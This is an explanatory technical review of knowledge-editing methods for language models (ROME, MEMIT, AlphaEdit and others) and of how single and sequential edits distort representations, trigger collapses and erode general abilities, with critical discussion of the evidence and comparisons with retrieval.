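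Each of the world's 2,048 entities had its own token and a place in three unrelated circular orders. Each order had eight relations, which gave the entity one, two, three or four places away, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a total of 24 relations and 49,152 facts. The training text was 100 million random walks that alternated between entities and relations, with every step true. The transformer had two layers and a residual stream of only 24 dimensions.

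Nishi and colleagues found that, averaged over the three orders, the unedited model recalled 97% of the facts it had seen. It also scored 97% on facts it had to infer because the training text gave only the reverse, such as that A is B's anticlockwise neighbour if B is A's clockwise neighbour. On unseen combinations of two relations it scored 87%. For each relation, the entities' vectors formed a ring in the correct order.

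They then used ROME to edit single facts in the first MLP layer. For each edit, one order contained the edited fact, a second supplied facts for the method to preserve (the "retain" relations), and a third played no part in the edit (the "test" relations). The orders rotated through these roles. Corrective edits fixed facts that the model had learned wrongly, while counterfactual edits replaced a right answer with an entity one to four places away from it. The number of places is called the edit distance.

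To measure distortion, Nishi and colleagues recorded the distance between every pair of entity vectors before the edit, in a matrix D, and after it, in a matrix D*. Their measure is

R = ‖D* − D‖ / ‖D‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. R is zero if every distance stays the same.

### One edit, thousands of lost facts

Correcting a single mistake lowered recall by about 22 percentage points in all three orders. A counterfactual edit lowered it by less than 2 points at distance 1, about 67 at distance 2, and between 75 and 78 at distance 4. The edited entity is one of 2,048, so almost all the lost facts were about other entities.

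Some old answers should change after a counterfactual edit, because the altered fact and the remaining facts no longer fit a single circular order. But moving one entity by up to four places would restore a consistent order and change facts about only a dozen or so entities. The model was therefore not working out the consequences of the edit. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) argues that consistent edits require both a model whose relations are suitably structured and an editing method that preserves that structure. This model had the structure, but ROME did not preserve it.

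R rose from 1.8 at distance 1 to about 22 at distance 2 and 28 at distance 4. Nishi and colleagues give no unit, but the figures are almost certainly percentages, so R went from about 0.02 to 0.28. If 1.8 were a plain ratio, the changes would be nearly twice as large as the original distances, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of less than 2 points. If only one entity moved, and its distance to every other entity changed by as much as a typical distance between entities, R would be only about 3%. So an edit at distance 1 may have moved little besides the edited entity, but an edit at distance 2 must have moved many others.

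Across the corrective edits, R accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905). But R is a crude measure of shape, and a high R alone does not show that a ring has broken up. If four entities sit at the corners of a square and two neighbours swap places, R is 0.29, about the same as after ROME's worst edits, although the vectors still form a perfect square. Enlarging the square by 29% gives the same value, although the entities keep the same arrangement. Nishi and colleagues chose a measure that counts swaps because a swap changes which entities are next to each other.

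They also published pictures of edited rings, which look torn or crumpled after the more damaging edits. They chose which entities to plot partly based on the edited model's answers, so wrong answers could make a ring look more broken than it is. However, the raw projections also show flattening and clustering.

### Does the distortion cause the loss?

R and accuracy could be correlated only because both depend on how much an edit changes the weights. Nishi and colleagues reply that they set the edit distance themselves, and that larger distances produced both more distortion and lower accuracy. They consider this close to a direct intervention on the arrangement and "compelling evidence" of a causal link, though not formal proof.

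But edit distance also affects the size of the weight change. For a given subject, the new answer affects ROME's update only through the length and direction of the value shift δ. The search for the new value stopped soon after the model began to give the new answer, so a nearby answer probably needed a shorter δ. A longer δ increases every leak in proportion, whether or not the entities form a ring. The study does not control for this. One could rescale δ to the same length at every edit distance, or compare each edit with a random weight change of the same size. If accuracy still fell with distance, the arrangement would be a much more convincing cause.

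Two other results do not fit easily with the view that edits cause damage by forcing a contradiction into a ring. Corrective edits make the model's knowledge more consistent, yet at distance 1 they do far more damage than counterfactual edits. The damage was also nearly the same in all three orders, although the edited fact belonged to only one of them and the model represents them separately. Both results could still fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which damage depends on how far the edit has to move a vector.

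Nishi and colleagues repeated the counterfactual edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET. The table gives results for the order not involved in the edit. Each cell shows the drop in recall in percentage points, followed by R as a percentage.

| Method | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 67.0; 21.9% | 76.1; 26.5% | 77.9; 28.7% |
| MEMIT | 51.9; 7.5% | 64.0; 8.4% | 70.3; 7.7% |
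| AlphaEdit | 47.5; 6.9% | 59.6; 7.6% | 66.1; 7.0% |
| PMET | 43.4; 6.1% | 44.3; 5.8% | 52.7; 6.3% |

At distance 1, every method lost less than 2 points. The newer methods also lost less when correcting mistakes, between 2 and 7 points in this order compared with 22 for ROME.

Nishi and colleagues report that the link between edit distance and distortion holds for all four methods. For MEMIT and PMET, however, R jumps between distances 1 and 2, then stays roughly level while accuracy keeps falling. MEMIT at distance 4 lost slightly more recall than ROME at distance 2, with about a third of the distortion, so R cannot be what determines the loss.

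The hypothesis might still hold under a better measure. Pairs that are far apart contribute most to R, but the model has to tell an entity from its close neighbours to answer correctly. A small distortion could scramble neighbours while leaving the ring's outline intact. A small stable region around each entity, like those Gupta and colleagues found for weekdays, could also explain the jump after distance 1, but nobody has checked for such regions in the artificial model.

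The tests of inference only modestly support the idea that reasoning is especially vulnerable to edits. Corrective edits lowered accuracy by 22 points on both direct recall and reversed facts. On combinations of two relations, they lowered it by about 30 points, which left 66% of the original accuracy. If the model looked up two facts in a row, and each lookup kept 77% of its accuracy as direct recall did, about 60% would be left. The extra step is therefore enough to explain the extra loss.

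### From two layers to large models

A single edit damages facts about other subjects far less in the larger models described so far, and even in the small models that Takahashi and colleagues trained on artificial facts.

One likely reason is that the model represents 2,048 entities in few dimensions. With the usual fourfold expansion, the vectors entering W₂ would have only 96 entries. By the rough 1/√D estimate for whitened keys, the typical interference coefficient between two entities would then be about 0.1, compared with 0.008 in GPT-J, so we should expect strong leakage whatever shape the entities' vectors form. Alternatively, the rings themselves may make the model fragile, since the facts in Takahashi's models had no such order. Training a much wider transformer on the same artificial world would help distinguish the two explanations.

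Nishi and colleagues also used MEMIT to edit Llama 3 8B Instruct, with prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of". The edits replaced the right answer, September, with August, July or June, which are at edit distances of 1, 2 and 3. The researchers combined twelve starting months with gaps of eight, nine and ten months to make 36 edits, and applied these in nine batches of four. They then tested the model on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a widely used set of exam questions on many subjects. As the edit distance grew, accuracy gradually fell and the ring of months at layer 19 became more distorted.

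The distortion is a side effect of the edits, not just a sign that they worked, because moving every answer the same number of places around the ring would have kept the distances between months the same. The broken ring is very unlikely to have caused the lower exam scores, since few exam questions depend on the order of the months. More probably, the same weight changes damaged both the ring and the other abilities. If so, the distorted ring might be a useful warning sign of wider damage.

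They measured the ring in the vectors at the prompt's last token, at the earliest layer where a ring was clearly visible. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found that the ring at this position appears only after the model has added the numbers, so a distorted ring there may be a result of wrong answers rather than their cause. Distortion at the month's token, in the early layers where Engels and colleagues intervened, would be better evidence that the ring's shape matters for reasoning.

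The same edits to facts about months also distorted the ring in Mamba 2.8B, which isn't a transformer, and the distortion again grew with distance. This suggests that the effect does not depend on attention. But Nishi and colleagues did not run MMLU-Redux on Mamba because it had not been trained to follow instructions, so the result can't show whether distortion is linked to reasoning.

Their evidence for other shapes is weaker. They used ROME on GPT-2 XL to move each of 25 European cities to another country. They measured edit distance by how far apart the countries' vectors were, because the model's vectors showed no clear tree, although cities and countries form one in principle. After Paris moved to Spain or the United Kingdom, the vectors for all the cities and countries drew closer together, more so for the United Kingdom. Across the 25 cities, moving a city to the farthest country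 produced on average only 15% more distortion than moving it to the nearest. In the artificial world, by contrast, increasing the edit distance from 1 to 2 multiplied R by twelve.

Distortion in GPT-2 XL does not necessarily mean lost answers, since single ROME edits barely lower the model's CounterFact locality. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a different geometric account, based on fragile directions in which a model's vectors normally vary little. This account does not assume that these directions carry meaning, so here too a large relative change is not in itself a loss of knowledge.

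### Leaks between facts and damage to a shape

Damage to a shared shape is different from a leak between two facts, but leaks can produce it. After a ROME edit, the edited layer's output for entity i moves by pᵢδ, where pᵢ is its interference coefficient with the edited entity. The vector from entity j to entity i therefore changes by

(pᵢ − pⱼ) δ

If every entity had the same coefficient, the ring would shift along δ without changing shape, and R would be zero at that layer. Differences between the coefficients distort the ring, and later layers can amplify or reduce the distortion.

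Either kind of damage can therefore occur without the other. A large leak that affects every month equally leaves their order intact, although later layers may process the shifted ring incorrectly. A leak too small to change the answer for any single month could still move two neighbouring months so close together that the model gives wrong answers to questions that depend on their order. Tests that check facts one at a time would miss this, but questions that combine several relations within a group would be more likely to reveal it.

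The distinction also matters for repairs. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the shattering results and adds a penalty meant to preserve the original model's geometry. For a weight change Δ and average key product Σ = E[kkᵀ], the penalty is ‖ΔΣ^(1/2)‖², which equals the average squared change in the layer's output for ordinary keys. MEMIT already penalises the same quantity, up to a constant. This penalty limits how far vectors move, which indirectly limits distortion, but it is the same for a uniform slide of the ring as for a scramble of the same average size. A penalty on changes in the distances between related concepts would test the shape hypothesis more directly.

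## How damage builds up over many edits

Facts keep changing, so a model in use would need one edit after another, each applied to weights that earlier edits have altered. Most methods eventually ruin a model under such sequential editing. One cause is that the leaks between overlapping keys add up. Researchers have also found other causes, including an error in ROME's code that could ruin a model with a single edit.

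### Collapse after one edit

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, applied edits from CounterFact and zsRE one at a time, each to a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J or Llama-2-7B. Running full benchmarks after every edit would have taken too long, so they measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model gives each token. At a perplexity of 50, the model is on average as unsure as if choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Benchmark scores fell as perplexity rose, and Yang and colleagues counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse.

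On CounterFact, ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2. One of the harmful edits to GPT-J replaced "NATO" with "FIFA" in "Canada is a part of the NATO". The worst edit to GPT-J raised the model's perplexity from 50 to 184,391 and cut its accuracy on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, from 75% to 52%. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, fell from 61% to zero.

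Fewer than 0.4% of the records caused a collapse, so collapses barely changed the average scores. The locality score can also mislead on a single edit, because a few short factual questions are too small a sample to show whether a model still works. After an edit that made Microsoft the manufacturer of Motion, an Apple product, GPT-2 XL had perfect locality but a perplexity of 6,275, and its accuracy on PIQA was close to chance. After another edit that moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto, locality was zero but perplexity was unchanged.

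### Two keys in one formula

As Gupta and colleagues found in *Rebuilding ROME*, the cause lay in the code rather than in the method. The code mixed the averaged key kₑ with k₀, the subject's key without prefixes, and so computed

Ŵ = W + (vₑ − Wk₀)(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹k₀)

When the same key is used throughout, the denominator is the squared length of the whitened key, which is well above zero for an ordinary subject. Using two different keys multiplies this denominator by p, the interference coefficient between them, so the code made the update too large by a factor of 1/p. This hardly matters if the keys are nearly the same, but it is disastrous if they barely overlap.

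Such an edit can look successful because the edited prompt still produces the new answer. Under the formula, its key k₀ gets exactly the intended shift. But when the same subject follows other text, its key is close to kₑ and gets about 1/p times that shift.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same error and worked out why it harmed only some facts. The denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused a collapse and 9.6 for ordinary edits in GPT-2 XL, and 0.04 and 12.8 in GPT-J. In almost all the edits that caused a collapse, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. A first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, and in these models its internal vectors differ greatly from those of later tokens. When the researchers put random text in front of the prompts, the keys became normal.

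Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral add a marker at the start of every input, so the subject is never the first token. When the researchers removed the marker, these models also collapsed on facts where the subject came first. The 21 Llama-2 cases instead involve subjects that end in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and nobody has explained why that matters.

Using the averaged key everywhere stops the collapses. For the same set of harmful edits to GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity fell from 26,085 to 71, compared with 69 for the unedited model. However, most of these edits then failed, with success rates of 5% in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama-2, whereas the rate for other facts usually exceeds 90%. They failed because the edit now responds to the averaged key, but the test prompt produces the very different key of a first token. Adding random text before the test prompt raised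 success to between 91% and 100%, but this is not a practical solution.

The correction makes a large difference in sequential editing, where one bad edit ruins everything after it. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 successive CounterFact edits to GPT-J. Compared with the original code, using one key raised success from 62% to 98%, generalisation from 59% to 96% and locality from 52% to 60%. Since CounterFact compares only two answers, a model that had lost all its knowledge would still score about 50%. The scores of about 50% that Meng's group reported for ROME after 10,000 edits probably reflect such a collapse.

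A locality of 60% is still far below the unedited GPT-J's 83%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the updates keep getting larger and that the model's other abilities still decline, so a slower kind of damage must also be occurring.

### Jumps and steady growth

In *WilKE* (2024), Hu, Cao and colleagues, who later derived the interference coefficient, saw both kinds of damage in one experiment. They made 1,024 ROME edits in a row to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and tracked the norm ‖W‖ of the edited matrix. The norm climbed slowly, with sudden jumps, and ended hundreds of times higher than it began. Particular facts caused the jumps whatever the order of the edits, and also when edited alone.

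The two-key error explains the jumps better than the choice of layer does. Gupta and colleagues treat the jumps as the same phenomenon as the collapses, and using one key removes them without changing the layer. Hu and colleagues attribute the jumps to editing at the wrong layer, because the same facts caused no jump at some other layers, and their method chooses a layer for each fact. That choice could still have helped indirectly. In the two GPT models, the vectors of first tokens cluster more tightly in later layers, so the two keys may have been more alike at an early one.

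When Hu and colleagues left out the facts that caused jumps, the norm grew much less, but it still grew steadily and performance still declined. They call this slower damage toxicity buildup. They define toxicity as the change that remains in the weights after someone edits a fact and then edits it back. A database would return to its original state, but a model usually does not, and ROME's formula shows why. Both edits use the same key, so together they change the matrix by

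(v′ − v)(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

where v is the original value and v′ is the value that the second edit finds. This is zero only if v′ equals v. But the search for v′ looks for any value that makes the old answer very likely, not for the one that the model had before.

ROME is not the only method that enlarges the matrix. Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, made 2,000 edits in a row to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and PMET, and the norm grew every time. They found this surprising, since a change can also make a matrix smaller. But growth is what one would expect from a change Δ that has no particular relation to W. The squared norm after the change is

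‖W + Δ‖² = ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, Δ⟩ + ‖Δ‖²

For unrelated matrices the middle term is close to zero, so the norm goes up.

Ordinary training also enlarges the matrices. When developers trained Llama-2-7B further on 20 billion tokens of Python code, its matrix norms grew without apparent harm. Gupta, Fang and colleagues suggest that this growth is harmless because all the matrices grow together, whereas an edit enlarges only one or a few.

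They then ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through the edited models. In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream was unchanged up to the layer that ROME edits, but after that layer its vectors got shorter as edits accumulated. After 2,000 edits, the vectors at layer 40 were about half their original length. The same group later found that the edited layer's output gets longer at the same time, which gives that layer more influence over the prediction.

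Editing also shifted the layers' vectors. In the unedited model, a linear classifier could tell the vectors of any two layers apart almost perfectly. In the edited model, starting just after the edited layer, the same classifiers often assigned vectors to the wrong layer. The later layers therefore receive inputs unlike those they learned to process, which could damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts.

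### Which directions of the weights change

A growing norm does not show which part of the matrix matters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked for that part with singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the input's component along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and writes the result along the output direction uᵢ. The pieces with the largest singular values largely determine what the matrix does.

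Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on several language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. When they kept only the components with the largest singular values, enough to make up 5% of the sum of all singular values, the model retained about 63% of its original performance. Most of these tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing may account for some of the retained performance.

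Zhang and colleagues next added random changes of equal norm to different groups of directions. Changes to the strongest directions sharply reduced performance, while changes to the weakest ones had almost no effect. They call it paradoxical that the most important directions are also the most fragile. This may be because ordinary keys lie mostly along the strong input directions. A change to those directions would then alter the layer's output for almost every token, while an equally large change elsewhere would rarely have any effect.

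A final experiment applied 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. Edit success and GLUE scores were stable at first, fell quickly after round 10, and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. The strongest directions in the edited matrices gradually rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to their original positions. But the overall similarity between the strongest parts of the original and edited matrices dropped sharply only after about round 15. Performance had already been falling for several rounds by then, so this similarity measure would be a poor early warning of damage.

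Experiments that protect these directions give better evidence that they matter. When Zhang and colleagues filtered out the part of each MEMIT update that affected the strongest directions, the method still achieved 83% success on zsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama-3. Without this filter, MEMIT degraded rapidly. The filter also makes each update smaller, which may account for some of the benefit.

### Fragile directions in the model's vectors

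Ren and colleagues instead trace the danger to directions along which a model's internal vectors normally vary very little. They took the vectors that one layer produces for n samples of text, subtracted their average, and arranged them as the columns of a matrix H. The singular value decomposition of H gives a set of perpendicular directions uₖ, each with a singular value σₖ. The squared coordinates of all n vectors along uₖ add up to σₖ², so the typical size of a coordinate (its root mean square) is σₖ/√n.

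Suppose an edit moves a vector by cₖ along uₖ. The relative change is the size of this move divided by the typical size of the coordinate:

Rₖ = |cₖ| / (σₖ/√n) = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

The edit is small compared with normal variation in that direction if Rₖ is much less than 1, and larger than that variation if Rₖ exceeds 1. For a fixed cₖ, halving σₖ doubles Rₖ. The table gives the range of singular values in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial share of the variation.

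| Layer | Effective rank | Largest σ | Smallest σ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,249 | 194 | 0.0000034 | 57 million |
| 15 | 3,177 | 505 | 0.00012 | 4 million |
| 30 | 2,066 | 4,922 | 0.000039 | 128 million |
| 31 | 1,023 | 13,003 | 0.0031 | 4 million |

With the 100,000 samples Ren and colleagues used, an edit at layer 5 that moves a vector by 0.001 gives an Rₖ of about 0.0016 in the strongest direction and about 94,000 in the weakest. If they used standard 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps only about seven significant digits, a singular value tens of millions of times smaller than the largest could be mostly rounding error. But the argument depends only on some directions being far weaker than others, not on the exact figures.

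After 1,000 MEMIT edits in a row, the largest relative changes (Rₖ) at layer 30 were in the directions with the smallest singular values (σₖ). Ren and colleagues add that even one edit can push Rₖ above 1 in many directions. But Rₖ is almost bound by definition to be largest where σₖ is smallest, because dividing by a tiny σₖ gives a large number unless the edit barely changes that direction.

The measurements of single edits are also odd. At layer 30, the average length of the change was 9.00, with a standard deviation of 1.66, for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit alike. These methods change the weights differently and should not give identical results, so the measurement may have captured something besides the edit.

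Ren and colleagues say that their theory concerns "relative fragility, not semantic importance", and they do not assume that edits concentrate in the weak directions. A large Rₖ therefore indicates that abilities are at risk, not that they have been lost. To relate Rₖ to actual damage, they compared its median with performance as edits accumulated. The rank correlation with edit success was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even the strong correlations are weak evidence that distortion causes damage, because both increase with the number of edits.

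In the simplest version of the theory, every edit pushes in the same direction and Rₖ grows in proportion to the number of edits. In practice, the weak directions soon drift, and Ren and colleagues expect this to worsen the damage.

Zhang and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with this account. They found that disturbing the weak directions of the weights, on the input or the output side, did little harm, and their repair even steers edits into those directions. These directions should overlap considerably with the weak directions Ren and colleagues found in the output of W₂, because a matrix usually produces little output along the directions where its singular values are small. Zhang and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they intervened on particular directions, whereas Ren and colleagues mainly observed which ones had changed.

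### The loss of general abilities

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), Gu, Xu and colleagues measured how editing affected performance on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarisation, dialogue and sentiment analysis. They edited GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter Llama models with facts from the zsRE dataset. Scores fluctuated but tended to fall as edits accumulated, and larger batches of edits usually did more harm. A single edit with KN, a method that changes individual neurons, reduced LLaMA-1's scores to almost zero on every task.

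To explain the decline, Gu and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL's weights before and after ROME edits. After one edit, 20% of the entries in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value. After 15 edits, 73% had. The total absolute change grew about sevenfold over those 15 edits. Fifteen equal changes would have added up to 15 times the first one if they all pointed in the same direction, but only about four times if their directions were unrelated. The edits therefore seem to have partly reinforced one another, which affects how fast interference between facts builds up.

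Gu and colleagues say the damage comes from overfitting to the edited facts. Their figures show that the weights changed a great deal, but not that this change was overfitting.

The number of edits a model can take depends heavily on the method and the facts being edited. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, found that most methods began to damage Llama-2-7B's abilities within 20 edits, while PMET did little harm even after hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models they tested answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Models tuned to follow instructions declined more slowly. Larger models held up better under ROME, but size made no clear difference under MEMIT. Some safety scores, such as those for recognising toxic text, fell after only dozens of edits.

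The damage depends heavily on which facts are edited. Yang and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B with all 107 facts that had caused collapses, one after another, and separately with 107 ordinary facts. The first set ruined the model under all four methods. With the ordinary facts, perplexity after ROME's edits was 37.5, almost the same as before. MEMIT raised perplexity to 100 and cut accuracy on a set of real search questions from 18.6% to 1.2%, though Yang and colleagues describe it, too, as stable on ordinary facts.

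Tasks that need several steps of reasoning appear just as vulnerable. Ren and colleagues tested edited reasoning models on mathematics problems. ROME lowered accuracy by less than 3 points on average after 10 edits, but after 100 edits accuracy was almost zero. AlphaEdit stayed close to the original accuracy after 100 edits.

### Why tests flattered the methods

These failures went largely unnoticed partly because the usual tests gave the model a lot of help. *The Mirage of Model Editing* introduced QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering collections. The researchers edited only facts that a model had got wrong, so the edits were corrections rather than false statements. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%, but when Llama-2-7B-chat had to answer unaided after a single edit, the average success rate across six methods was 38.5%.

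That average includes two methods, GRACE and WISE, that store new facts in added components and did very badly. ROME scored 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2% and fine-tuning 61.1%. These are poor results for a single edit, though less dramatic than the headline figure.

The researchers then removed the help one step at a time, using 3,000 of the questions and Llama-3-8B. Each row in the table includes the changes from the rows above. The figures are success rates, in percent, after one edit.

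| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test with teacher forcing | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Prompt also contains a task instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Model continues from its own output | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Model decides where its answer ends | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The largest drop comes in the last row. The usual tests cut the output off at the length of the right answer, so they miss any errors that follow. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another correctly answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on April 1st, but then contradicted itself by adding "ends at noon on April 2nd", which is harder for a user to overlook than repetition. In many of the failures, therefore, the model produces the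 new fact but makes an error afterward.

After 1,000 edits in a row, the corrected version of ROME answered 0.1% of the edited questions correctly in each of three models, and MEMIT at most 0.2%. Even with teacher forcing, ROME scored only between 3% and 11%, so the models had broken down. Gupta and colleagues report 98% success after 5,000 edits, but they used an older model, different facts and CounterFact's more lenient scoring.

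Fine-tuning kept more of its edits, between 23% and 53%, but its locality fell to 20% or less in all three models. MEMIT did better when all 1,000 edits were made in one batch, though no method reached 30% with Llama-3 in the batch tests. In a smaller test with five batches of 20, each new MEMIT batch erased part of the earlier ones, and later batches succeeded less often.

### Retrieval as an alternative

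Ren and colleagues also asked whether weight editing is worthwhile when a system can look facts up instead. They compared it with SCR (selective contextual reasoning), which three of them had proposed in 2025. SCR leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores new facts as text, retrieves those relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The models generated their own answers, and another language model judged the answers.

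The table gives percentages for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, on zsRE. The first column of figures is the average of all four measures after single edits, and the other columns are for sequential editing.

| Method | Single edits: average | Success | Generalisation | Locality | Portability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
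| ROME | 24.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| MEND | 26.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 22.4 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 24.2 |
| SCR | 56.6 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 | 60.2 |

SCR outperformed every weight-editing method that Ren and colleagues tested, including after single edits. Of those methods, only AlphaEdit still worked after sequential editing. It did better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 69% success and 56% generalisation, but locality and portability were still below 9%. Reasoning models are difficult to edit partly because they can return to the old fact while working towards an answer, even after an edit has changed the first word they produce.

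The comparison favours retrieval because with SCR the model reads the new fact in its prompt, while an edited model has to recall it. Ren and colleagues therefore treat SCR as a reference point rather than a direct competitor. SCR also makes every answer slower, because the system has to search its store and process a longer prompt, whereas an edited model runs as fast as before. Ren and colleagues suggest that weight editing may still work under carefully limited conditions or with better constraints on the updates. But for someone who needs many facts updated and can accept slower answers, these results give little reason to change the weights.

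## Methods that limit the side effects

Retrieving facts instead of editing them leaves the weights intact but slows every answer, so researchers have kept looking for safer ways to edit. Some methods limit how each update changes the weight matrix, some control how successive updates combine, and some try to separate the edited fact from other facts about the same subject before changing it. Others store edits separately from the weights and decide for each question whether to use them.

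### Updates that preserved keys cannot trigger

AlphaEdit lets an edit respond only to directions that existing keys do not use. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start from 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia, as MEMIT does, and make them the columns of a matrix K₀. They then compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, a set of perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue of each direction is the sum of the keys' squared components along it. If a direction u has an eigenvalue of zero, then

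|K₀ᵀu|² = uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = 0

so u is perpendicular to every preserved key. These directions span the null space. With unit vectors along them as the columns of Û, the projection P = ÛÛᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the null space and removes the rest. It follows that PK₀ = 0, and for any change Δ,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀

The layer returns its old value for every preserved key, however large Δ is.

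AlphaEdit drops the old keys from MEMIT's sum of errors, because P already protects them, and instead penalises large updates and changes to earlier edits. For a single first edit, its formula reduces to

Ŵ = W + δ(Pkₑ)ᵀ / (1 + |Pkₑ|²)

This is MEMIT's update for one fact with P in place of C₀⁻¹. MEMIT reduces the weight of common directions, whereas AlphaEdit removes them. If keys have two entries and the preserved keys use only the first, projection turns the edited key (1, 1) into (0, 1). The preserved key (1, 0) then gets none of the value shift, but the edited key gets only half, because the denominator is 2. An edited key almost entirely along preserved directions would get almost none of the shift, so its edit would fail.

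A true null space exists only if the preserved keys leave some direction unused, and 100,000 varied keys would almost certainly use all 16,384 dimensions in GPT-J. Fang and colleagues therefore treat every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero, which makes the protection approximate:

‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ 0.01 ‖ΔP‖²

The same bound applies to the sum of all updates so far, so the maximum change to preserved facts grows in proportion to the size of that sum. A lower threshold would tighten the bound but leave fewer directions for storing new facts. The bound does not cover facts whose keys are unlike those in the sample.

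Three other methods restrict the update in simpler ways. RECT, which Gu and colleagues proposed in their study of general abilities, keeps only the entries of an update that are largest relative to the old weights. PRUNE limits the growth of the edited matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. ENCORE (2025) stops the search for each new value early and penalises growth in the matrix's norm.

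Fang and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with RECT, PRUNE and MEMIT on Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The figures are percentages.

| Method | CounterFact: success | Generalisation | Locality | zsRE: success | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 34.6 | 31.3 |
| PRUNE | 68.3 | 64.8 | 49.8 | 24.8 | 23.9 |
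| RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 | 86.1 | 80.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 94.5 | 91.1 |

AlphaEdit did best on every measure, but locality still fell by 22 points. Its advantage depends on the model. In GPT-J, MEMIT alone reached 98.6% success on CounterFact, so AlphaEdit mainly improved locality, from 64% to about 75%.

### Where the protection fails

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced the success, generalisation and locality scores after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000 edits. Each table cell gives the success score followed by the locality score on CounterFact, in percent.

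| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5; 66.1 | 49.2; 51.3 | 48.5; 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 99.8; 75.7 | 48.3; 51.4 | 97.8; 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5; 66.5 | 48.2; 46.7 | 47.5; 44.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3; 69.0 | 49.0; 49.5 | 69.4; 52.9 |

All four models scored close to chance after 5,000 edits, so they had apparently collapsed. GPT-J's later recovery is hard to believe, because nothing in AlphaEdit restores lost edits. Its final score covers all 10,000 edits, so it must have given the new answer for at least 4,783 of the first 5,000 facts, after failing on about half of them in the 5,000-edit test. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact, and a fault in that earlier test would also explain it. Llama-3-8B's collapse is more credible, because Liu and colleagues, who studied norm growth, also saw AlphaEdit fail on Llama-3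 after about 4,000 edits.

Llama-3-8B lost general abilities as well. By 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU exam questions had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1. It also became worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

More worryingly, the models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, even though their success scores matched the original ones. Suresh and Hariharan replaced a suspect text-generation function, which brought the unedited models close to their published scores but did not help the edited ones. Either the code contains another fault or the usual scores miss serious damage.

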